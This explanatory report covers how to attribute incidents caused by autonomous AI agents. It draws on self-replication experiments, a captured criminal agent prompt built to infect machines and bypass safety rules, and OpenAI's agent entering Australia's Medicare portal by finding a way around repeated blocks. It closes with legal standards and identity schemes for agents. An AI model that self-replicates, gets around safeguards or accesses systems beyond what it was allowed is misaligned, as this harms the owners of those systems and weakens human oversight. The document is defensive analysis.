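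*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a family from Palisade Research's experiments. In one test, the researchers gave a single prompt to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a deliberately vulnerable machine in the United States and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help.

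In the experiments, each copy passed on the original prompt, so its wording could be used to link related copies. The rest of the set-up differed between copies, including folder locations, start-up scripts and the format of the settings. If 20 copies have identical set-ups, a person or an ordinary script probably installed them all. If the set-ups vary, agents are more likely to have installed them, though people can also be inconsistent.

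Timing can help in the same way. Each replication in these experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, largely because a copy includes its own model. Ten copies that start within the same minute therefore look more like a central deployment than ten successive generations of an agent copying itself. This doesn't apply to an agent that copies only its harness and keeps using a hosted model, because copying may then take just a few seconds.

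Two copies of an agent can be related even if no large transfer of data took place between their machines. In most successful runs, the new copy got its weights from its parent, which did produce such a transfer. In a smaller number, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead. An investigator who relied only on transfers to trace which copy came from which would have treated those copies as unrelated to their parents.

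A complete tree of copies shows what started each copy, but not who decided that the agent should replicate. Air and colleagues had told the first agent to replicate, so their instruction led to the whole chain even though no person started the later copies. Investigators should therefore look at the instructions that all the copies share.

### Symantec's agent had been told to spread infections

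In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an agent that looks for AI models exposed to the internet and uses them to plan attacks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the researchers had built a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. That summer, the agent's operators sent the honeypot their entire working prompt, apparently expecting a real model to carry it out.

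The prompt gave the model about 74 tools for scanning the internet, stealing databases and credentials, and controlling a botnet. In a directive they named "Skynet" mode, the operators ordered the model to keep finding and infecting machines and to install cryptocurrency miners on them. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators also added text meant to get around commercial models' safety rules.

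A human almost certainly set this goal. The prompt contained an explicit order to scan and infect, and a request that the model play a companion devoted to the operator. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, quotes the researchers as saying, "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work". A victim who found one of the miners and saw an agent choosing its targets without supervision might well have thought the agent had decided to spread by itself.

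It is much less clear whether anyone was still directing the agent when the honeypot captured the prompt. A harness can send the same prompt to every new model it finds for as long as its machine stays on. The Conficker worm similarly went on infecting computers for years without any sign of new orders from its makers. A second request, with a concealed script for installing mining software, arrived from a different address a day later, but either a person or the harness could have sent it. If the agent had been abandoned, unpaid bills would not eventually stop it, because it runs on models that other people pay for. The miners produced Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transfers, so outsiders would struggle to see whether anybody collected the money.

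The published descriptions also don't show that the agent copies itself. They mention orders to infect machines, install miners and reinfect machines that had been cleaned or lost, but no orders to install the agent on those machines. A single harness running in one place could do all of this. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec saw what the operators wanted the agent to do but not whether it could do it.

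The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were scans for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files. Many unrelated people and programs make such requests, so the number of addresses is not a count of the agent's copies.

### Can models copy themselves without help?

How plausible it is that an agent is spreading without anyone's orders depends partly on what models can do. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which separately tests the abilities needed for self-replication, including obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench didn't test whether a model could complete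 all the steps in sequence, and failure at any essential step would prevent replication.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI cautions that it saw these improvements only in controlled, simplified environments.

Palisade's experiments did cover the whole sequence, and success rates rose quickly from older to newer models. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. On the same basis, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, compared with 0% for GPT-5. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 12 of all 82 runs, or about 15%. The 33% rate is the better guide to what a determined operator could achieve, because an operator can get around some refusals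 by describing the task differently.

The test machines were easy targets because each had one planted weakness, no defences and enough processing power to run the model, and the prompt told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. Household devices are much more common, and Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion weights could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Their simplified tests of the full sequence left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

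An agent could also rent its computing power. Air and colleagues put the price of a single processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. An abandoned agent that rents machines for months must therefore be paying with leftover credit, income or someone else's account. Each of these leaves records that an investigator can ask for, whereas a copy on a hijacked machine may leave only a higher electricity bill.

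In its 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, the evaluation organisation METR considered agents that acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid being shut down, all without human control. METR found no decisive barrier that would stop sufficiently capable agents from doing this on a large scale. The finding concerned what future agents could do, and METR did not report that any had done it.

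There is much less evidence that agents would start to replicate without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, but its report covers models released up to October of that year. Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under pressure to keep a service running. Those models had a goal that more copies would serve, although nobody had asked them to spread for its own sake. An investigator who finds no order to spread in an agent's instructions should therefore check for such a goal before concluding that the agent acted without human prompting.

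## Stating the finding and acting on it

A finding should give separate judgements on the agent's model, its account, its operator and the operator's intent, because different actions depend on different judgements. A company deciding whether to cancel a key needs to be sure about the account. A prosecutor also needs to be sure about the operator and the intent.

### Wording the finding

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA analysts responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by this, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now use a fixed scale, set out in a directive called ICD 203:

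| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state their confidence separately from the probability, as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their sources are and how well they agree. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a 70% estimate of an intruder's presence that is based on a rumour. The directive tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Companies often give only the confidence level. When Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence", readers could not tell whether it meant 80% or 99%.

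In the library's case, suppose that firm B, which hosts the model, finds the agent's commands in its own log. It also reports that dozens of unrelated machines used the design studio's key that week. The administrator has the agent's notes but not its original instructions. The finding might then look like this:

| Question | Judgement | Confidence, and why | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
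| Model | Firm A's model almost certainly chose the commands | High: firm B's log has the same commands at the same times | Signs that someone altered either log |
| Account | The studio's account almost certainly paid for the model | High: firm B's billing records show the charges | A second key in the agent's files |
| Operator | An unidentified intruder with the studio's leaked key likely ran the agent | Moderate: many strangers had the key, but the agent used the contractor's old login | A payment for the rented machine from the contractor's card |
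| Intent | The operator likely wanted the agent to enter other people's machines | Low: nobody has the original instructions | The instructions, or the operator's messages to the agent |

The administrator would add, in the same form, whether anyone is directing the agent and whether it is copying itself. People who hold other records can use the last column to see what to look for. The investigators will also find it harder to explain away new evidence, because they have already said there what would change their minds.

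Stating each judgement separately also stops readers from overestimating the whole story. Suppose it is 98% likely that the studio's account was used. If it was, there is a 70% chance that an intruder was using it, and if both are true, a 60% chance that the intruder meant to attack the library. The chance that all three are true is 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 41%. The headline "Intruder used studio's account to attack library on purpose" would probably be wrong, even though each part is likely to be right.

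### How much evidence each action needs

| Action | Evidence needed | Who suffers if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an address or key | Reasonable suspicion that the agent uses it | A legitimate user, usually briefly |
| Contacting a suspected operator | A plausible link | The investigation, if the operator deletes evidence |
| Naming an operator publicly | At least "very likely", with evidence outsiders can check | The person named, and the accuser if that person sues |
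| Civil suit | More likely than not, by the end of the trial | A defendant who has to pay for a defence |
| Prosecution | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of every part of the offence | An innocent defendant |
| Sanctions | In EU courts, a "sufficiently solid factual basis" | Someone who loses access to their money without a trial |
| Claim against a state | No agreed standard, but very strong for grave charges | Relations between the two countries |

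The first three standards are matters of judgement, while the others come mostly from law. An administrator can block an agent without deciding who operates it. The library's finding is easily strong enough for firm B to cancel the key and for the administrator to warn the studio. It is too weak to justify naming the contractor publicly, because it points to somebody else.

Governments can sanction people whom police can't arrest. In December 2016 the US Treasury sanctioned Bogachev, whom prosecutors had named as an administrator of GameOver Zeus but could not bring to trial. Officials may base sanctions on secret intelligence, so outsiders can seldom judge how strong the case is. Sanctions might work well against someone who runs agents, because cloud and model companies in the sanctioning country would have to refuse that person's business.

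### Claims against a state

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, agreed on voluntary norms for states' use of computer networks. They advised a state that suffers an incident to consider all the relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. They also said that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government, and that states should substantiate their accusations. A rented server in Russia is therefore very little evidence that the Russian government is responsible.

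A government is responsible for what its army units do, generally even when they exceed their orders. It would presumably also be responsible if a unit's AI agent did something nobody had ordered.

It is much harder to hold a government responsible for the acts of a private group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that this support was not enough to make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control" of an organised group, but the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

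Agents make effective control harder to prove. A ministry might pay a criminal group to collect foreign health data, and the group might pass that goal to an agent, which picks the victims. Nobody at the ministry would have chosen the hospitals the agent attacked, or even heard of them. "State-sponsored", the label Anthropic used for GTG-1002, may describe payment or encouragement that falls well short of the legal test.

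The victim's government can make a weaker claim, which needs less proof, that another state knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online. The 2015 norms also ask states not to allow this. If the government sends the other state the server's address and the activity continues for months, the government can show that the other state knew.

### When nobody asked the agent to break in

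Most computer-crime laws punish only people who knew or intended what they were doing. If an operator's agent broke into a system the operator had never heard of, a prosecutor may be able to prove who ran the agent and still have no crime to charge.

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the American law firm Alston & Bird, applies the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to three situations. A person who tells an agent to break in is in much the same position as someone using any other hacking tool. If the person gives a vague goal to an agent known to be good at hacking, the case may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was. If neither the operator nor the developer could reasonably have expected a break-in, criminal intent is very hard to prove. The firm knew of no criminal case under the Act about hacking that an agent did autonomously.

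Wilful blindness gives prosecutors a partial answer. Under this rule, people can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding facts that would show them a crime. An operator who switches off an agent's logging to avoid learning how it gets results could be liable. Earlier incidents also matter, and Alston & Bird note that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis of an otherwise unexpected break-in.

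A victim may have a better chance in a civil court. In a civil claim under the same Act, the victim must still prove the required mental state, but only on the balance of probabilities. A negligence claim doesn't require knowledge, only a failure to take reasonable care. California has also passed a law that generally stops defendants from escaping civil liability solely because their AI acted autonomously. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a court provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The order is on hold during an appeal, but the judge relied heavily on the fact that Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Victims who know the operator should therefore tell it in writing that its agent has no permission.

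### If no operator turns up

A finding that doesn't identify the operator can still be useful. Firm B can cancel the key, the studio can dispute its bill, and the library can share the agent's indicators so that other victims can recognise them. If the library sues an unnamed defendant, a court may also let it take over a domain that the agent uses. The library still has to tell its users if the agent took their personal data.

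The investigators can also give the unknown operator a label, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, so that they can link later evidence to it. They should record which facts justify the label, because using the same public harness is not enough to tie another incident to that operator. The victim can also look at other parties, such as a company that left a server open, but it would need evidence that the party was careless, and failing to identify the operator is not evidence of that.

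### OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In the Australian case, nobody disputed who was responsible. The argument was over what the agent had done.

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an OpenAI agent entered the site on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts the entry at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in California, so the dates agree. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards, and someone had set it to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from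 another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese announced the incident on 23 September and said the agent had reached non-public files after finding a way around blocks that had repeatedly stopped it.

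Two days later, Martin (2026) questioned in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* whether the agent had needed to hack anything. Reporters had checked old copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive and found that the site had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, and the site's code directed visitors who wanted statistics to an address that needed no password. The same code listed internal file names, which might explain how the agent knew them. The files that Albanese said the agent had written to the server might have been chart images, which the portal saved whenever a visitor requested a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporters it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

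The archived code is good evidence that the portal let strangers in, but the linked copy dates from April 2025, 14 months before the agent arrived, so the settings could have changed. The code also doesn't show what the agent did once inside. OpenAI's email of 10 September says the model went beyond reading public pages and found "a way to make the server carry out instructions", which let it read parts of internal program files and create a small test file. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, and Services Australia's testers confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September.

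The two accounts are compatible. The email also says that the model needed no private account or password, which is consistent with guest access being open. The agent probably got in through guest access and then very likely made the server do something its owners had not intended. By 25 September, neither side had released the agent's logs, which would be the best evidence of whether the portal had first refused the agent, as Albanese said.

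### What Asymmetric Security could see from outside

In late September, a team from a security company spent 48 hours searching public records for more of this activity. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026) that the agents had reached test versions of several websites, including one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Some of these test sites returned data, but as far as the team knew, all of it was already public. The agents had also probed a wider set of sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic.

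Majid and colleagues separated attempts from successes. They found requests for hidden configuration files on a climate research site but no evidence that these worked. They also found an attempt to make a US Department of Education database return extra records, but did not verify that it succeeded. A finding should make the same distinction, because "targeted the department" could describe anything from one failed request to a stolen database.

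They also say that some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so public information can't rule out access to sensitive data. Finding no evidence is reassuring only to the extent that evidence would have survived. Suppose the initial chance that an agent had read something sensitive was 10%. If surviving records would reveal this 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they would reveal it only 40% of the time, the chance is still about 6%.

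OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records in the Medicare portal. OpenAI can check its own records, but it has an interest in the answer, and outsiders would need the logs to verify its claim.

### Did OpenAI commit a crime?

The government set up a taskforce. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it would examine whether anyone had broken Australian law, though he called the impact relatively minor because the data were aggregated statistics (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

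A prosecution looked difficult from the start. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access covers data protected by an access control system, and requires that a person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Open guest access would weaken the argument that the data was protected, and OpenAI's statement that the access was unintentional bears on intent. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it learned of the incident only in August.

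Australian law lets prosecutors prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. They would want to show that OpenAI had ignored warnings, but the public evidence contains none from before the break-in. The first visits to the German wiki from OpenAI's addresses came on 21 June, three days after the agent entered the Medicare portal, and the alerts connected with the Hugging Face attack came later still. The company's own messages might show that it knew earlier, but none have become public.

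On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from its review and accepted them all. It withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested the reason was national security. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Early coverage mentioned a possible referral to the federal police, but by early December there seems to have been no public word of a police investigation or charge.

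The review also suggested a new offence for a company that develops an AI model that causes harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This would largely remove the problem of intent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

As worded, though, the offence applies to whoever developed the model, and it would have to cover operators too if it is meant to deter careless ones. It covers OpenAI, which both developed the model and ran the agent. In the library's case, it would apply to firm A, which had nothing to do with the intruder, but not to an operator who had rented firm A's model.

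### Naming early or waiting

Suppose that acting on a suspicion brings a benefit B if the suspect is the operator and causes a harm C if not. If p is the probability that the suspect is the operator, acting does more good than harm on average when p is greater than C / (B + C). If a false public accusation is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, p has to be above 90%. For a private question to the suspect, the benefit might be ten times the harm, and then p only has to be above about 9%. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about them, but no single level of confidence is right for every action, because the benefits and harms differ.

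Naming someone early can stop further harm, warn other victims and prompt people to keep their logs. But naming the wrong person can ruin an innocent person's reputation or worsen a dispute between governments, and it leaves the real operator free to continue. Anyone who had blamed North Korea for the 2018 Olympics attack in its first week would have fallen for planted evidence. Waiting makes most sense when a record that could settle the matter is on its way, such as a reply from a hosting company. If no more evidence is expected, waiting only gives the existing evidence time to disappear.

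OpenAI didn't need to wait to tell Services Australia, because it already knew whose agent it was. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company held off after mid-August because it wanted to give a full account. On 29 September, OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament, according to *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White).

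The delay left the vulnerability open for at least another four weeks, and anyone else could have found it in that time. The email arrived 84 days after the break-in. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save the relevant ones, and Services Australia took five days to confirm that the problem was real.

In mid-August OpenAI could have phoned the agency and said something like, "One of our agents almost certainly entered your statistics portal on 18 June. We don't yet know everything it read. Please keep your logs from that day, and we'll call again on Friday."

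## Identifiers and records that must exist before an incident

OpenAI was able to email Services Australia and say whose agent had entered its portal because OpenAI had kept records of its own runs. Most victims never get such an email. Several proposals would help them by attaching a name or number to each agent, or by requiring companies to identify their customers and keep logs. These measures work only if they are in place before the agent misbehaves.

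### A number for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own ID, like an aircraft's tail number. An instance is roughly one user's session, so two customers using the same model would have different IDs. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that started the instance or were started by it. The company hosting the agent would issue the ID and send it with the agent's requests to other services.

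In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this by tracing network addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

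An attacker could copy a genuine ID and attach it to another agent. Cryptography can tie an ID to a particular output, but Chan and colleagues still warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations, and they say an ID should probably not be the only evidence.

An agent's ID doesn't have to name a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe a separate step, identity binding, in which someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. They compare this to car licence plates and registries. The link can be hidden from all but authorised parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale, and no general scheme seems to have come into wide use since.

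### One signed request, step by step

Signed web requests are further along. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on them, Web Bot Auth. The group adopted a draft in September 2026, although *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal site, lists April 2026 as the deadline for the group's specifications.

Willison captured a signed request from ChatGPT's agent on 4 August 2025. It works like this:

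1. OpenAI holds a private key, which makes signatures. It publishes the matching public key, which can only check them, at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
2. OpenAI's software signs the website's name, the type of request, the page's path and the address chatgpt.com. The signature also covers the time (20:53:58 UTC), an expiry time exactly one hour later, the key's ID and a nonce, a random value meant to be used once.
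3. The website reads the address in the request, downloads the public keys from it, and picks the one with the right ID.
4. The website checks that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired. It may also check whether it has seen the nonce before.

The website's owner now knows that somebody with one of OpenAI's keys signed the request, but not which ChatGPT user set the task. The working group's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), states that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator but classes the access as "intermediary", which means that end users can control the agent. To find the user, the website's owner would have to send OpenAI the request's time, path and nonce, and OpenAI would need to have kept logs that match them to an account.

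The signature in Willison's example is also weak evidence of an attack, because it covers the page's path but not any search terms after the path or any data sent with the request, where an attack would often be. Someone who intercepted the request could reuse the signature with different data until the signature expired. The draft lets an agent sign this data too, but doesn't require it.

A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the draft provides no way to revoke one. The owner can remove the matching public key from its list, but websites may still accept signatures from the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the list, which could take a day in the draft's example.

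Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, calls keys a pseudonymous form of identity because anyone can publish a new key at a new address. A key lets a website recognise a returning visitor, but someone still has to connect the key to a name.

### Address ranges and delegation records

Publishing address ranges is simpler. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* has separate lists for different products, such as its cloud coding service. OpenAI warns that the lists can change, so an administrator should save a copy on the day of the incident. As in the German wiki case, these addresses identify a network but not a user. Meunier and Major add that when a company rents its addresses from a cloud provider, there is little to link the published list to the company using them.

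A delegation record names both the agent and the person it acts for. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) explains that when an agent borrows its user's access token, every log shows only the user. Since 2020, OAuth, a common standard for granting access to accounts, has had an option for tokens that name both the person who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. The contractor's login alone could have been used by the contractor, an agent or a thief. If the library had required tokens with both names, its log could have shown that an agent was acting for the contractor.

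Most other work on delegation is at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys credentials that bind an agent to its owner. GLEIF, which runs a global system of company identifiers, wants to extend it to show which organisation sent an agent (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). At the IETF's November 2026 meeting, participants in a session on auditing agents were still discussing what a working group should cover.

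A bill in Estonia would let people register an "agent code", which authorities could look up to see whom an agent acts for. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. According to *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026), only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, and experts warned of security risks. Registration would be voluntary, so the code would mostly identify people who have no reason to hide their connection to an agent.

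### What companies have to check, keep and report

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. The reporting requirement came from an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later, and the department seems never to have finalised the rule. Some companies verify their customers voluntarily. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI has required a government identity document from organisations before they can use some of its advanced models.

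The United States has no general rule on how long hosting or model companies must keep logs. The authorities can order a provider to preserve the records it already has for 90 days, and then for another 90. A library that wants such an order has to persuade them to issue it. The EU used to require telecom companies to keep traffic records for six months to two years, but its highest court struck down that law in 2014 because it intruded too much on privacy.

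| Place | In force | Proposed or not yet in effect | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | California: developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers; New York's 72-hour reporting rule for developers, due in January 2027 | The 2023 executive order on AI |
| EU | Developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the Commission; cloud companies warn national authorities of significant incidents within 24 hours | Six months of logs for "high-risk" AI systems, which a 2026 deal postponed to December 2027 | The law on keeping traffic records |
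| India | Hosting companies verify customers and keep their details for five years; logs kept for 180 days; incidents reported within six hours | | |
| China | Real names for domains and internet access; network logs kept for six months; serious incidents reported within hours | | |
| Estonia | | The agent code | |
| Australia | | Mandatory reporting of AI breaches | |

No law in the table requires every agent to carry an identifier. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reported in June that the US senator was preparing legislation. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quoted intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that the US government had no unified identity system for agents across its agencies.

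The reporting duties on AI developers help less with attribution than they could, because the reports go to officials, as OpenAI's report on the German wiki did, and not to victims. The thresholds are also high. Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, so a developer would probably not have to report an agent that quietly reads a library's files. A duty to notify the owner of the system the agent entered would be much more useful to investigators, and might have prevented the delay in Australia.

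### Three agents

| Measure | A law-abiding firm's agent strays | A criminal runs an open-weight model | An agent uses stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Leads to the firm through its host | Missing or invented | Leads to the person who was robbed |
| Signed request | Leads to the host, whose logs lead to the firm | Missing, or signed with a throwaway key | May be genuine, but leads to the wrong account |
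| Address range | Identifies the host's network | Seldom applies | Identifies the host's network, not the thief |
| Delegation record | Names the firm's employee and the agent | Missing | Names the person who was robbed |
| Customer identity check | Confirms who the firm is | Helps if the criminal rents machines | Confirms who was robbed |
| Kept logs | Show what the agent did and who set the task | Help if a hosting company or victim has them | May show the thief's connections |
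| Reporting duty | May make the firm or developer come forward | The criminal ignores it | The account's owner may report the theft |

Identifiers work best with operators who would respond to a inquiry anyway. They are still worth having, because such operators' agents can stray, as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all did in 2026. But an agent can lose its identifier when it strays. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through a machine belonging to another company's customer, so Hugging Face would have received unsigned requests even if OpenAI had signed every request leaving its own network.

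Against a criminal who runs an open-weight model, the most useful measure is probably an identity check at companies that rent out processors, though this does nothing about small models or hijacked machines. Chan and colleagues (2024) leave agents without a host as an open problem. They suggest a free automated service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, like the one that already issues security certificates for websites, but a criminal could request a new ID from it each day.

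When credentials are stolen, every identifier can be valid and still point to the wrong person. Even if the design studio had passed a strict identity check, the check would only have led the administrator to the studio faster. A valid identifier also doesn't prove that an agent was involved, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). Logs help most with stolen credentials because they can show that strangers were also using the studio's key.

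### When a missing identifier means something

A missing signature is suspicious only if most legitimate agents sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and address ranges, and six imitated ordinary Chrome browsers.

Suppose 1% of the agents visiting a website are malicious and that they never sign. The likelihood ratio for a missing signature is then 1 divided by the share of legitimate agents that don't sign.

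| Share of legitimate agents that sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an unsigned agent is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 95% | 20 | 17% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |

At the index's rate of one in 30, a missing signature is almost worthless as evidence. Even if the rate were 95%, five out of six unsigned agents would be harmless. The calculation also assumes that the website already knows the visitor is an agent, which it can't tell from a missing signature because people's browsers don't sign either. Meunier and Major are right, for now, that a website learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature.

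OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that this browser signs its requests, so a visitor that claims to be the browser but has no valid signature is probably an impostor. Before concluding this, an administrator should check that no intermediate server removed the signature, which OpenAI mentions as a cause of failed checks.

Websites currently give agents a reason to hide their identity. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with software that was identical except for the name it sent. When the name was ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused the visit, compared with 0.5% when it was Firefox. In a smaller test, Anthropic's real page-fetching tool, which connects from a published address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an unverified visitor using the same name. Honest agents therefore have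 good reason to prove who they are if they can, and to pose as a browser if they can't. As more of them pose as browsers, investigators can infer less from a missing identifier.

### Privacy and anonymity

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that identifiers would let companies link a person's activities across many services. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing because they may include the person's aims and limits. Her example is someone who asks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

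A service often needs to know only whether an agent has permission, which it can check without learning who gave it. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual. The service would then see only the host's key, and the host would release the customer's name only in response to a legal demand. This seems the best compromise for attribution, but it makes the host's records valuable to thieves and governments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both risks in their 2024 proposal, and no signature scheme removes them.

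PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* describes a stronger form of anonymity, in which tokens prove something about a visitor but the issuer can't link them to the person. These tokens protect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone researching an illness. They would also leave nobody who could tell an investigator who the visitor was, so a service can't offer this degree of anonymity and still be able to identify visitors after an incident. The article also repeats a warning that, once such a system exists, "what gets proven can expand".

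Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's approval programme for signed agents is centralised gatekeeping, because it requires an application and minimum traffic levels. The draft standard itself lets anyone publish a key without asking permission. But Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries decide most refusals, so a small operator with a valid key may still need their approval. Approval doesn't guarantee good conduct, and Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces continuing checks on bots the company has already verified.

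Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and think agents without an ID should still be able to use services. Following this approach, the library might leave its public catalogue open to anonymous agents but require a delegation record for any agent that logs in to a server.
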